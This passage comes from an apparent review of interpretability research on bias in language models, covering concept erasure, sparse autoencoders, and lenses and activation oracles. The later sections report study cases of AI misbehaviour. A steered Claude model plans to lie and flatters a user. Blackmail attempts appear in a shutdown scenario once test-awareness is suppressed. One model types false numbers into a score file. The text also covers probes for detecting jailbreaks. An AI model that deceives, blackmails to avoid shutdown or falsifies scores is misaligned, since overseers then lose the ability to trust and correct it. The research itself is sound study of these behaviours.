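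The evidence that important connections change is stronger. In Llama 3, only 33% of the 300 most important connections for "we" prompts were also among the top 300 for "they" prompts. After Llama 2 received further training on Shakespeare, only 2% of its most important connections for "we" prompts were still in the top 300. A map of these connections could therefore become outdated even after training unrelated to the bias. GPT-2 Small was much more stable, keeping 92% of its connections after the same training.

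Prama and colleagues call the bias entangled with general language ability because patching the important connections also harmed other skills. But patching random connections did about as much harm. In Llama 3, patching the top 1% of connections reduced performance on a test of everyday reasoning by 54%, and patching random ones reduced it by 50%.

The damage to basic prediction was worse. Perplexity, roughly the number of tokens a model chooses between at each step, rose by about 101,000 with the targeted patches and 303,000 with the random ones. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so the randomly patched model predicted text worse than if it had given every token the same probability. An intervention this crude can't show whether a more careful edit could remove the bias without harming the model's other abilities.

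## Removing a concept and checking what remains

If researchers have correctly located a bias inside a model, deleting it should end the biased behaviour and leave the model's other abilities intact. This makes removal a more demanding test than steering.

### Projection

The simplest way to delete a direction is projection. For a vector v of length 1,

x' = x − (x · v)v

The product x · v measures how far the activation x lies along v, and the formula subtracts that much of v from x. In the earlier toy model, the gender direction was (2, −2, 0), which becomes v = (0.71, −0.71, 0) when scaled to length 1. The activation at "nurse", (4, 1, 5), lies 2.12 along v, so the formula subtracts (1.5, −1.5, 0) and leaves (2.5, 2.5, 5). The activation at "engineer", (1, 4, 5), lies −2.12 along v and also becomes (2.5, 2.5, 5).

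The toy model can no longer link nurses with women, but it also can't distinguish nurses from engineers. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, so the two jobs would still differ in other ways. But projection removes everything along the direction, whether or not it relates to gender.

### Removing gender from word vectors

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, applied projection to word vectors trained on Google News. They took the differences between ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and found the main direction these differences share. They projected this direction out of words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", but kept it in words like "queen". They also adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that both words were equally close to "babysit".

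To test the result, they generated 150 analogies from the vectors and showed each one to ten people. The share of analogies that at least half the raters called stereotyped fell from 19% before the edit to 6% after it. For the analogy "he is to doctor as she is to", the original vectors gave "nurse" and the edited ones gave "physician". Scores on three standard tests of word vectors hardly changed.

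Bolukbasi and colleagues also described "indirect bias". "Receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and they calculated that gender accounted for 67% of its similarity to "softball". After the edit, "receptionist" was no longer among the five occupations closest to "softball", but "bookkeeper" fell only from second place to fourth.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, measured how much of this indirect bias remained and concluded that the edit had mostly hidden the bias. "Nurse", for example, was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". In one test, they took the 1,000 words that had leaned most strongly towards either gender and used an algorithm to sort the edited vectors into two groups, without giving it the words' original lean. The groups matched that lean for 92.5% of the words, compared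 with 99.9% before the edit. In another test, they trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 words to predict the original lean of 4,000 others. It was 88.9% accurate on the edited vectors and 98.3% accurate on the originals.

Some of the information they recovered may be subject matter. The words that leaned most strongly female included "bra" and "petite", and those that leaned male included "rookie" and "training camp". An algorithm that separated clothing from sport would do well on this test even if the vectors contained nothing else about gender. But as Gonen and Goldberg point out, software that sorts job applications could discriminate through such words. If past employers favoured men, the software can learn to favour the vocabulary of men's applications without using the gender direction.

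### What a linear eraser guarantees

A direction based on ten pairs of words may not capture every average difference between words that lean female and words that lean male. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that if an edit gives all groups the same average activation, no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected penalty than one that ignores the input and always gives the same answer. It also proves the converse, that any edit with this effect must make the averages equal.

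The first half of the proof starts from the fact that a linear classifier's average output over a group equals its output at the group's average activation. The usual penalties are convex, so outputs that vary around an average incur an average penalty at least as large as giving that average every time. If all groups share the same average activation, the classifier can therefore do no better than giving everyone the same output.

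LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible, as measured by the mean squared distance:

x' = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part related to the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that simple projection is the special case where the activations already average zero and vary equally in every direction.

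The six messages from the earlier probing example show the difference between projection and LEACE. The threats had activations (2, 1), (4, 3) and (6, 5), and the requests had (0, 1), (2, 3) and (4, 5). The two groups' averages differ only in the first number, so projection sets that number to zero in every message. LEACE uses the second number to estimate how much of the first relates to threats, then lowers the first number by only 1 in each threat and raises it by only 1 in each request. Both groups become (1, 1), (3, 3) and (5, 5).

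Here the two groups end up identical, but groups with equal averages can still differ. Suppose two threats have the values −2 and 2 after an edit, and two requests have −1 and 1. Both groups average zero, so the best logistic probe gives every message a 50% chance of being a threat. A nonlinear rule that labels anything more than 1.5 from zero as a threat gets all four right, and a transformer's layers can compute nonlinear rules. The guarantee covers a probe's penalty, not its accuracy, so even a simple cut-off that labels anything above 1.5 as a threat can get three of the four right.

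### When the bias comes back

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT's activations for short biographies. They trained a linear classifier to predict each person's profession from the activations, then compared how often it was right for women and men in the same job. The typical gap was 0.198. After they erased gender from the activations, the gap fell to 0.084, while overall accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they retrained the classifier on the edited activations, the gap rose to 0.158, reversing about two thirds of the improvement.

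*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a result that may explain this. Suppose there are equal numbers of nurses and engineers, and 90% of the nurses but only 10% of the engineers are women. If every nurse scored 1 on some direction and every engineer 0, women would average 0.9 and men 0.1. An eraser has to make these averages equal. If it also keeps nurses one point above engineers of the same gender, men must score 0.8 points higher than women in the same job. The edit that hides gender across the whole population therefore makes it readable among nurses.

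He and colleagues found the same pattern in models that process images. After they used LEACE to hide whether patients had a chest tube, a classifier could still detect the tube among X-rays with the same diagnosis. They propose a version of LEACE that equalises the averages within each task group. An auditor of hiring software would usually want this version, to check whether the software treats equally qualified men and women alike. He and colleagues also warn that a linear probe's failure on the data used to fit the eraser is not evidence that the erasure worked, because the mathematics guarantees that failure.

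Removal also needs a control, because almost any edit does some damage to the model. When Belrose and colleagues erased information about parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing an equally large random part of the activations left the error at 0.69, so the damage came from losing the part-of-speech information. An older erasure method raised the error to 3.24, so an auditor who relied on it would have overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

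### Realistic hiring prompts

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tried concept removal on a hiring task. Models read résumés with names that signalled race and gender, and decided whether to interview each candidate. The prompts included an instruction not to discriminate, and in this simple setting interview rates differed by race or gender by about 2 percentage points or less.

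The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the racial gap for the open model Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning removed the gap in commercial models, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

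Wherever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The racial preference is the opposite of the one found in the older experiment with human employers. The gap stayed about the same when Karvonen and Marks deleted Meta's statements about diversity, so those statements don't explain it. Developers' training against discrimination might explain it, but the study doesn't test this. Either way, a model's bias doesn't always match the prejudice in its training text.

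Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision depended on the candidate's apparent race or gender. Neither race nor gender appeared in its written reasoning for any of them.

To remove the bias, they found race and gender directions using a separate set of artificial scenarios. Instead of deleting a direction, they moved every activation to the midpoint between the two groups:

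x' = x − (x · u − b)u

Suppose activations for Black candidates average 10 along u and those for white candidates average 14. Then b is 12, and every activation moves to 12 along u. Projection would move them all to 0, far from the values the model normally computes. The difference matters because simple deletion left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

Karvonen and Marks applied the edit at every token and every layer of four open models. This reduced the gaps to under 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to under 1. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by between 0.1 points (Mistral) and 3.7 points (Gemma 3 12B).

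When résumés had no names but mentioned a college, the models favoured candidates linked to the historically Black institutions Howard and Morehouse over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. The edit also reduced this gap, although its directions were derived from names. The researchers acknowledge that colleges differ in more than race, but this is reasonable evidence that the directions represent something broader than a list of names.

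The experiment is good evidence of cause but a less complete explanation of the bias. Moving every candidate to the midpoint would remove a preference in either direction, much as blacking out the names on the résumés would. It doesn't show why a company description creates a preference, or which descriptions will do so.

### When a model stops representing race

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which less awareness of race coincided with more bias. The study compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with the "aligned" version, which Meta had trained further to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Explicit prompts asked the model how much it agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver". Implicit prompts, based on the association tests described earlier, asked it to match "black" and "white" with words like "revolver" and "wallet".

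| Prompts | Base model | Aligned model | Expected without bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 49.6% | 8.1% | about 0% |
| Implicit | 64.1% | 91.4% | about 50% |

Further training had reduced explicit bias but increased implicit bias. Sun and colleagues suspected that the aligned model was interpreting "black" and "white" as colours, and that its training against racial stereotypes therefore had no effect.

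The researchers looked for internal evidence in the smaller Llama 3 8B. They copied the activations at "black" and "white" from implicit prompts into a new prompt, which asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. Their score is the rise in the probability of "color" minus the rise in the probability of "race", so a positive score favours colour. The aligned model scored 0.188, almost the same as when the original prompt explicitly mentioned colour (0.189). It scored −0.345 when the prompt included names such as DeShawn and Jake, so it could represent race when the context was clear. The base model scored −0.022, close to neutral. When the models described their own activations, the aligned model mentioned race 74% less often than the base model.

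This led Sun and colleagues to try to reduce bias by adding race to the activations instead of removing it. They inserted activations from the phrase "Race: black and white" into the implicit prompts. Implicit bias in the aligned 8B model fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, and the edit worked best in the early layers. Retraining those layers on 431 examples that treated the two words as races reduced implicit bias to 42.3%. Explicit bias also fell, from 61.1% to 11.5%.

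These interventions support the causal claim, with some reservations. The 8B model was still heavily biased on explicit prompts, so it showed less of the contrast to be explained. Some of the retraining examples discussed workplace discrimination, so they may have taught the model to be careful about race as well as to notice it.

It is also debatable whether the original result shows racial bias, since the other meanings of the colour words may inflate it, as in the earlier association tests. With racially distinctive names, the aligned 70B model gave the stereotyped match 38.5% of the time, which is below chance. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever people could plausibly interpret it as racial. That standard is sensible for judging what users see, but meeting it doesn't establish that the model has a hidden prejudice about people.

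Karvonen and Marks removed information about race and Sun and colleagues added it, but the two remedies don't conflict because they address different tasks. A hiring model that can't distinguish the candidates' races can't treat them differently on that basis. In the association test, removing information about race would still leave the words "black" and "white" and their other associations.

### Keeping knowledge while removing stereotypes

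A model may need to know that DeShawn is more often a Black man's name without assuming anything about DeShawn's job. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) tested whether stereotypes about professions could be removed from Gemma 2 9B without removing its knowledge about names. The model assigned a race or gender to 400 names, which tested knowledge, and to 41 professions, which tested stereotypes. It also assigned an education level to each profession.

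Shan and Mueller measured race and gender bias as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's labels for a profession and an even split. For education, they used US labour statistics instead of an even split. They then switched off sparse autoencoder features, chosen either by their estimated effect on the answer or by their correlation with the demographic label. In each of these two main methods, they switched off 100 features per layer. In a third, they switched off only the features that were on both lists.

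| Features switched off | Chosen by | Change in job bias | Accuracy on names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race in names | effect | −34.2% | 94.9% → 92.9% |
| Race in names | correlation | +23.6% | 94.9% → 95.2% |
| Race in names | both | +96.0% | 94.9% → 95.1% |
| Gender in names | effect | −6.1% | 87.3% → 88.0% |
| Education of professions | effect | +75.5% | not applicable |
| Education of professions | correlation | −30.7% | not applicable |

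In the first row, racial bias fell by a third with little loss of knowledge, which is encouraging. Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotypes and demographic knowledge depend on independent mechanisms, but the other results make this hard to accept as a general claim. Removing the education features chosen by effect made the model assign a bachelor's degree to far too many professions. Racial bias also fell only on average. The labels for engineers and sheriffs became more even, while those for janitors and carpenters became more skewed.

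The race result also depended on the answer's format. When the model had to write the label before the word instead of after it, every method increased racial bias and reduced accuracy on names. If the features stored a stereotype, reversing the order should matter less.

The features chosen by effect responded most strongly to things like dates, numbers, computer code and technical terms. Shan and Mueller suggest that formal language acts as a proxy for competence, which the model links to race or gender. But the prompts were bare lists of words with hardly any formal language. The features may instead help the model produce a structured list, and switching them off may disturb its choice of labels. This would also fit the result of one of the gender edits, which reduced bias by 3.5% but raised the perplexity of the output by 70.5%.

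A test on ordinary sentences went better. In 240 sentences where a pronoun conflicted with a job's stereotype, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.6% after the researchers switched off gender features chosen by their effect. The other ways of choosing features raised it almost as much, to between 78.3% and 78.9%. The improvement is useful, but it is weak evidence that any one method found the stereotype.

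### Suppression and elimination

An edit can remove a learned association or only suppress its effect on the output. Karvonen and Marks designed their edit to suppress. They say they want to neutralise the influence of race and gender on decisions, not to delete the concepts. The edit acts while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who runs the model without it gets the old preferences back. Suppression may be enough for a job applicant, as long as the edit also works on untested prompts.

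Showing that a concept is completely gone is much harder. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the activations, unless researchers know in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, a network could store the concept in something like encrypted form, and no feasible probe would find it. A failed search therefore rules out only the kinds of trace it could detect.

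Trying to bring the bias back would be a more informative test. Researchers could train an edited model and a model that had never learned the stereotype on the same small amount of stereotyped text. If the edited model learned the stereotype much faster, the edit had probably left much of the association in place. If both took equally long, that would be better evidence that the association was gone than any probe's failure to find it.

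## Splitting activations into named features

Probes, steering and erasure all require researchers to choose a concept in advance. An auditor who tests for racial and gender bias will miss a prejudice she hasn't thought of. Sparse autoencoders instead break activations down into many components without needing examples of particular concepts. Researchers then try to work out what each component represents.

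### Three concepts in two dimensions

The method relies on superposition, the idea that a model can represent more concepts than there are numbers in its activations if the concepts' directions overlap.

Suppose a toy model's activations have two numbers, but it has to represent threats, flattery and appeals to guilt. Three directions in a plane can't all be perpendicular, but they can be 120 degrees apart:

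threat = (1, 0), flattery = (−0.5, 0.87), guilt = (−0.5, −0.87)

A message that contains only a threat has the activation (1, 0). Multiplying it by each direction gives scores of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so if the model ignores negative scores, it finds a threat and nothing else. If the message also contains flattery, the two directions add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The model finds the right concepts, but at half strength. If all three concepts are present, the directions cancel out and the activation is (0, 0), the same as for a message with none of them.

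Superposition therefore works best when few concepts are present at once, which is usually true of text. Real activations also have thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. Small artificial networks use superposition. For large models, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) treats it as a useful hypothesis that researchers have not tested very thoroughly.

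### The encoder, the decoder and the penalty

A sparse autoencoder is a small network with two layers. The encoder turns an activation x into a long list of feature values, most of which are zero:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The decoder uses those values to rebuild the activation:

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here eᵢ is a list of learned weights, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and bᵢ and c are learned constants. Software trains both layers to minimise the average of

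‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, scaled by λ, is the sparsity penalty, which discourages the autoencoder from using many features at once. The penalty multiplies each value by the length of its direction, ‖dᵢ‖, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking the values and lengthening the directions.

The penalty also makes feature values too small. Suppose the dictionary contains the three directions above, the activation is (1, 0) and λ is 0.1. If only the threat feature is active, with value f, the loss is (1 − f)² + 0.1f. This is lowest at f = 0.95, although the true value is 1. Some newer designs avoid this by limiting the number of active features instead of penalizing their values.

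Training may also produce features that the model doesn't use. Rebuilding (0.5, 0.87) from threat and flattery takes a value of 1 for each feature, for a total of 2. A single feature pointing along (0.5, 0.87) would rebuild it just as well with a total of 1. If threats and flattery often occur together, the penalty favours this combined feature, even though the toy model represents the two separately.

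### How a feature gets its label

A trained autoencoder gives each feature a direction but no name. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a standard way to label features automatically. Software collects passages that activate a feature strongly, others that activate it less, and random passages that don't activate it. A language model then reads these passages and describes the kind of text that activates the feature.

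To check the label, a language model then estimates how strongly new passages activate the feature. The score is the rank correlation between these estimates and the actual activations.

A dictionary's average score can be misleading. Smith and colleagues imagine a dictionary that would score very well on average because most of its features respond to particular pairs of words, even though it rebuilds activations almost entirely from a few unintelligible features. They recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often.

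### Bias and deception features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Early work on sparse autoencoders used small models, and it was unclear whether the method would work on large ones. In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream at the middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. Randomly chosen features were easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons.

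Some features responded to slurs, flattery, manipulation, betrayal, or people hiding their strength while waiting for a chance to act. The researchers tested what such features do by fixing one at a high value and observing the model's output.

| Feature | Multiple of its highest observed value | Claude's output |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias in professions | 5 | used "she" and "her" for a nurse, then explained that women have historically dominated nursing |
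| Hatred and slurs | 20 | alternated between racist abuse and self-condemnation |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 | called a user who claimed to have invented "stop and smell the roses" an unmatched genius |
| Secrecy | 5 | planned, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user |
| Internal conflict | 2 | revealed a word it would otherwise have claimed to forget |

Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into these features, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. We should expect a model trained on many stories of betrayal and flattery to represent both. The racist output also didn't mean that Claude would produce such abuse in normal use. Such a feature is evidence that the model represents a concept, which it can do without acting on it, much as people low in prejudice still know the stereotypes.

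The results show that the features can affect output. But the researchers set the features to between 2 and 20 times the highest values they had observed, so the experiments don't show how much the features matter at their usual strength. Very strong steering in the mortgage study has the same weakness.

### What a dictionary leaves out

Templeton and colleagues' autoencoders left up to 35% of the variation in Claude's activations unexplained. That part could be noise or information an auditor needs. Smith and colleagues tested this by training probes to recognise harmful requests from either a model's original activations or an autoencoder's reconstructions of them. With a standard set of autoencoders, using the reconstructions reduced the probe's AUC by 0.002 on familiar kinds of request and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

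Even very large dictionaries are incomplete. Claude could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. About 65% of its 34 million features were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues estimated that capturing a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with roughly a billion working features. Finding every feature with their methods would take more computing power than it took to train Claude.

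Larger dictionaries also divide concepts more finely, which is called feature splitting. The smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. There may be no correct number of features for sexism in a model, since a larger dictionary might divide it further.

Absorption is a more serious problem for monitoring. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the example of a feature for words that start with S. This feature may fail to activate on "short" because a separate feature for "short" has absorbed part of its direction. Similarly, a general feature for ethnic slurs might stay inactive on a slur that has its own feature, and software that monitored only the general feature would miss that slur.

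Dictionaries also differ between training runs. Barez and colleagues report that retraining a dictionary from a different random starting point often preserves fewer than half of its features. Common, clear features tend to reappear, while rare or context-specific ones vary more. An auditor who finds a feature for a subtle prejudice should therefore check whether it appears in a second dictionary.

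### Random dictionaries and random networks

Nobody knows the true components of a real model's activations, so it is hard to tell whether an autoencoder has found them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by creating artificial activations from 3,200 known directions. Each activation had 100 numbers and combined about 20 of the directions.

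In the more realistic version, some directions were common and most were rare. Four leading autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the directions they found were common ones. Autoencoders might therefore miss an unusual form of manipulation, though the test was demanding, with one active direction for every five numbers in the activation.

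When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. A similar design, BatchTopK, recovered 3 of the 3,200 but still explained about two thirds of the variation. Accurate reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right components.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real activations from Gemma 2 2B, but fixed parts of them at random values or kept feature directions close to their random starting points. On standard tests, these restricted versions did almost as well as fully trained ones.

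| Test | Fully trained | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of feature labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These scores seem to come from the mildest restriction, which required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. That still leaves considerable room to learn, because such a direction can have a similarity of up to 0.6 with a meaningful one, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. But versions with fixed random directions were also competitive. The results are strong evidence that the standard tests are too easy, as the researchers also conclude, but they don't prove that trained features are meaningless.

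Another control is to randomise the language model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2025 study in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights. As with the probes on untrained networks, these features may reflect only the words in the input. A feature might respond only to "mortgage" and receive an accurate label, even though the network has learned nothing about lending.

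### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In 2025 Smith and colleagues reported a test of whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including those disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They expected a classifier based on a few clear features to handle new jailbreaks better than an ordinary probe, which might learn accidental patterns in the training data.

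The researchers trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks the classifiers had not seen. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous instruction into capital letters.

The ordinary probe was almost perfect on the new prompts, with an AUC of 0.999. Even the best single feature could not fit the training data. Classifiers that used about 20 features could, but did worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

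Other researchers reached similar conclusions. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that autoencoders sometimes outperformed simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of those methods did not consistently improve results. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes promising results that repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong method to compare against. Smith and colleagues gave autoencoder research a lower priority, as part of a wider move towards practical problems that Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes.

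Autoencoders did help Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. They corrected this and similar flaws before training the classifiers. The correction also helped the ordinary probe, so the comparison slightly understates the features' value. However, simpler methods have found such flaws in other datasets.

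### Successes and the attempt to correct sycophancy

In the deception experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, 16 well-chosen features had almost as much effect on answers as a probe's whole direction. Smith and colleagues list other positive results, including possible uses in auditing. But they say most of the clear successes came from narrow settings, such as stopping a model from writing a certain kind of code.

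In *A Few Bad Neurons* (January 2026), O'Brien, Seto and colleagues used autoencoders to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. They trained a probe on autoencoder features to separate sycophantic answers from honest ones in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They then used the decoder to translate the probe's weights into scores for the model's own units, selected the top 3% or so, and retrained only the weights connected to those units.

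The next table shows how often the models preferred the sycophantic answer on three tests. For comparison, the researchers repeated the procedure with a probe trained on ordinary activations instead of features.

| Model and topic | Before | With autoencoder | Without autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, language research | 91% | 50% | 50% |
| 2B, philosophy | 90% | 50% | 54% |
| 2B, politics | 50% | 80% | 86% |
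| 9B, language research | 99% | 83% | 80% |
| 9B, philosophy | 99% | 61% | 70% |
| 9B, politics | 74% | 86% | 92% |

Sycophancy fell sharply on philosophy and language research but rose on politics in both models. The smaller model's scores of 50% are hard to interpret, because choosing at random between the two answers would give the same score. In separate tests, both models' positions depended less on the user's, but both accepted delusional statements slightly more often.

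The autoencoder made little consistent difference. It did better than the ordinary probe on philosophy and politics but worse on several other tests, especially with the larger model. The paper gives conflicting figures for the accuracy of both probes.

O'Brien and colleagues did not report retraining a random 3% of the units for comparison. It is therefore unclear whether they found units responsible for sycophancy or whether training almost any units on the same examples would have had a similar effect. The experiment shows that a small, targeted edit can change sycophantic behaviour, but not that such an edit can reliably correct it.

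### What a label can miss

A feature's label describes the text that activates it, but may not describe how the feature affects the output. The gender bias feature in Claude activated on discussions of inequality at work. When the researchers turned it up, Claude defaulted to "she" for a nurse and then commented on the stereotype, although an auditor might have expected the feature to make the model more careful.

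Labels also depend heavily on the examples that activate a feature most strongly. Templeton and colleagues found a feature whose strongest activations were about trains, bridges and tunnels, but which also responded weakly to instructions for fitting mechanical parts through holes. They note that, in at least some cases, the features most active on racist abuse respond weakly to subtler discrimination. A label based on the abuse would leave out this subtler discrimination, which is the hardest to find by other means.

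Knowing which features are active isn't enough to explain an answer either. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They switched off each active feature in turn and measured the effect on the answer, Sacramento. Features for Bryant, California and the Los Angeles Lakers were among the most important, but the Lakers feature was the 70th most active. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked, but it shows how an auditor could misunderstand an answer even with accurate labels for the active features.

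Barez and colleagues recommend three checks on a feature's role. Switching the feature off should remove its concept from the model's responses, switching it on should be enough to produce the concept, and its effects should be limited to that concept.

### Why race may have no single feature

Tripathy and Buckmann failed to find race features in the mortgage study. They suggest that the information is spread over many features, which would explain the result. Templeton and colleagues point out that a model could identify New York City by combining a feature for large cities that aren't capitals with one for places in New York State. A model could likewise represent race by combining features for names, neighbourhoods, colleges and dialect.

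For example, suppose a set of applications uses 50 typically Black names equally often, and the dictionary has a separate feature for each name. Each feature is 1 when its name appears and 0 otherwise. Each is active for only 2% of the Black applicants, so a search for a feature that is active for most Black applicants will find nothing. But the sum of the 50 features is 1 for every Black applicant and 0 for every white applicant. A linear probe can learn that sum, and so can the later layers of the model.

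Harmful intent may be similarly spread out, which would explain why a probe could detect it easily when no single feature could. Smith and colleagues consider this possibility, but also suggest that harmful intent may be a single concept that their autoencoders failed to learn. Their results fit both explanations.

Barez and colleagues suggest that a probe or another method trained on labelled examples may be more reliable than a dictionary when an auditor can already name the concept. A dictionary is more useful for finding patterns that nobody thought to test for, such as the question marks in Smith and colleagues' data.

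## Translating activations into words

A sparse autoencoder describes every activation with the same list of features, and someone still has to work out what each feature means. Three other kinds of tool turn an activation directly into text. Lenses produce a ranked list of words, activation oracles answer questions, and natural language autoencoders write short descriptions. People can read this output easily, but that also makes them more likely to believe its mistakes.

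### Lenses

To predict the next token, a model multiplies the residual stream after its last layer by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, which gives every token a score. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers.

The logit lens works well near the end of a model, but it relies on all layers representing words in the same way. Suppose a toy model has two numbers per activation and two words in its vocabulary, "please" with the row (1, 0) and "pay" with the row (0, 1). If the activation at a middle layer is (3, 1), the logit lens scores "please" at 3 and "pay" at 1. But if the later layers usually swap the two numbers, the activation will probably end up as (1, 3), which gives "pay" the higher score.

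Researchers at Anthropic corrected for this in 2026 with the Jacobian lens, which they introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They calculate how a small change to an activation h at one layer would change the final activations at the same position and later ones, then average over a thousand texts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The lens multiplies h by J before it applies the vocabulary matrix. In the toy model, J swaps the two numbers, so "pay" gets the higher score. Because J is an average, the lens finds words that an activation would tend to make the model write across many contexts, even if the model isn't about to write them now.

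The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens's output just before the answer, and when they replaced its direction with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, swaps like this moved the new item into the model's top five answers in 88% of trials. The researchers also split each concept's usual vector into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The first part held only 6 to 7% of the variation, but swapping it worked in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The lens therefore captures a part of the activation that is small but has a large effect on what the model reports.

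In a version of the blackmail scenario, the lens's top words included "leverage" and "scandal" as Sonnet 4.5 processed emails about an executive's affair, and "threat" and "survival" as it processed news of its planned shutdown. "Fake" and "fictional" also appeared. Removing the directions for 28 tokens like these two reduced the share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The representation of being in a test therefore seems to have affected behaviour, although the model still refused to blackmail anyone in 93% of runs.

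The word lists are weaker evidence on their own. Any careful reader of those emails would notice the leverage, even with no intention of using it. In another test, "manipulation" appeared while Claude Opus 4.6 was typing false numbers into a score file, so the word referred to manipulating data, not a person. The lens can also only show concepts that fit into a single token.

In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described a refinement called the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates*. Some positions in a text produce very noisy measurements, which distort the average. The J++ lens groups similar activations, calculates a separate J for each group, and combines these using learned weights that mostly discard the noisy groups. In preliminary tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

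### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained to play Taboo by hinting at the word "tree" without writing it. An oracle given this model's activations named both the aim of the game and the secret word.

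Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. Researchers can create these by giving a model an instruction, such as to discuss quantum mechanics, and asking the oracle about activations from the conversation that follows. Karvonen and colleagues added classification questions and trained the oracle to predict the surrounding text, and each addition improved the results.

An auditor could ask an oracle whether a model represents its user as a woman, but the question itself suggests an answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question changed scores by up to 10% in either direction. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle may also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations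 and answer from that text, as any reader could.

### How a natural language autoencoder learns

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paper is mainly about a method that needs no questions. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a description, and the other, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation.

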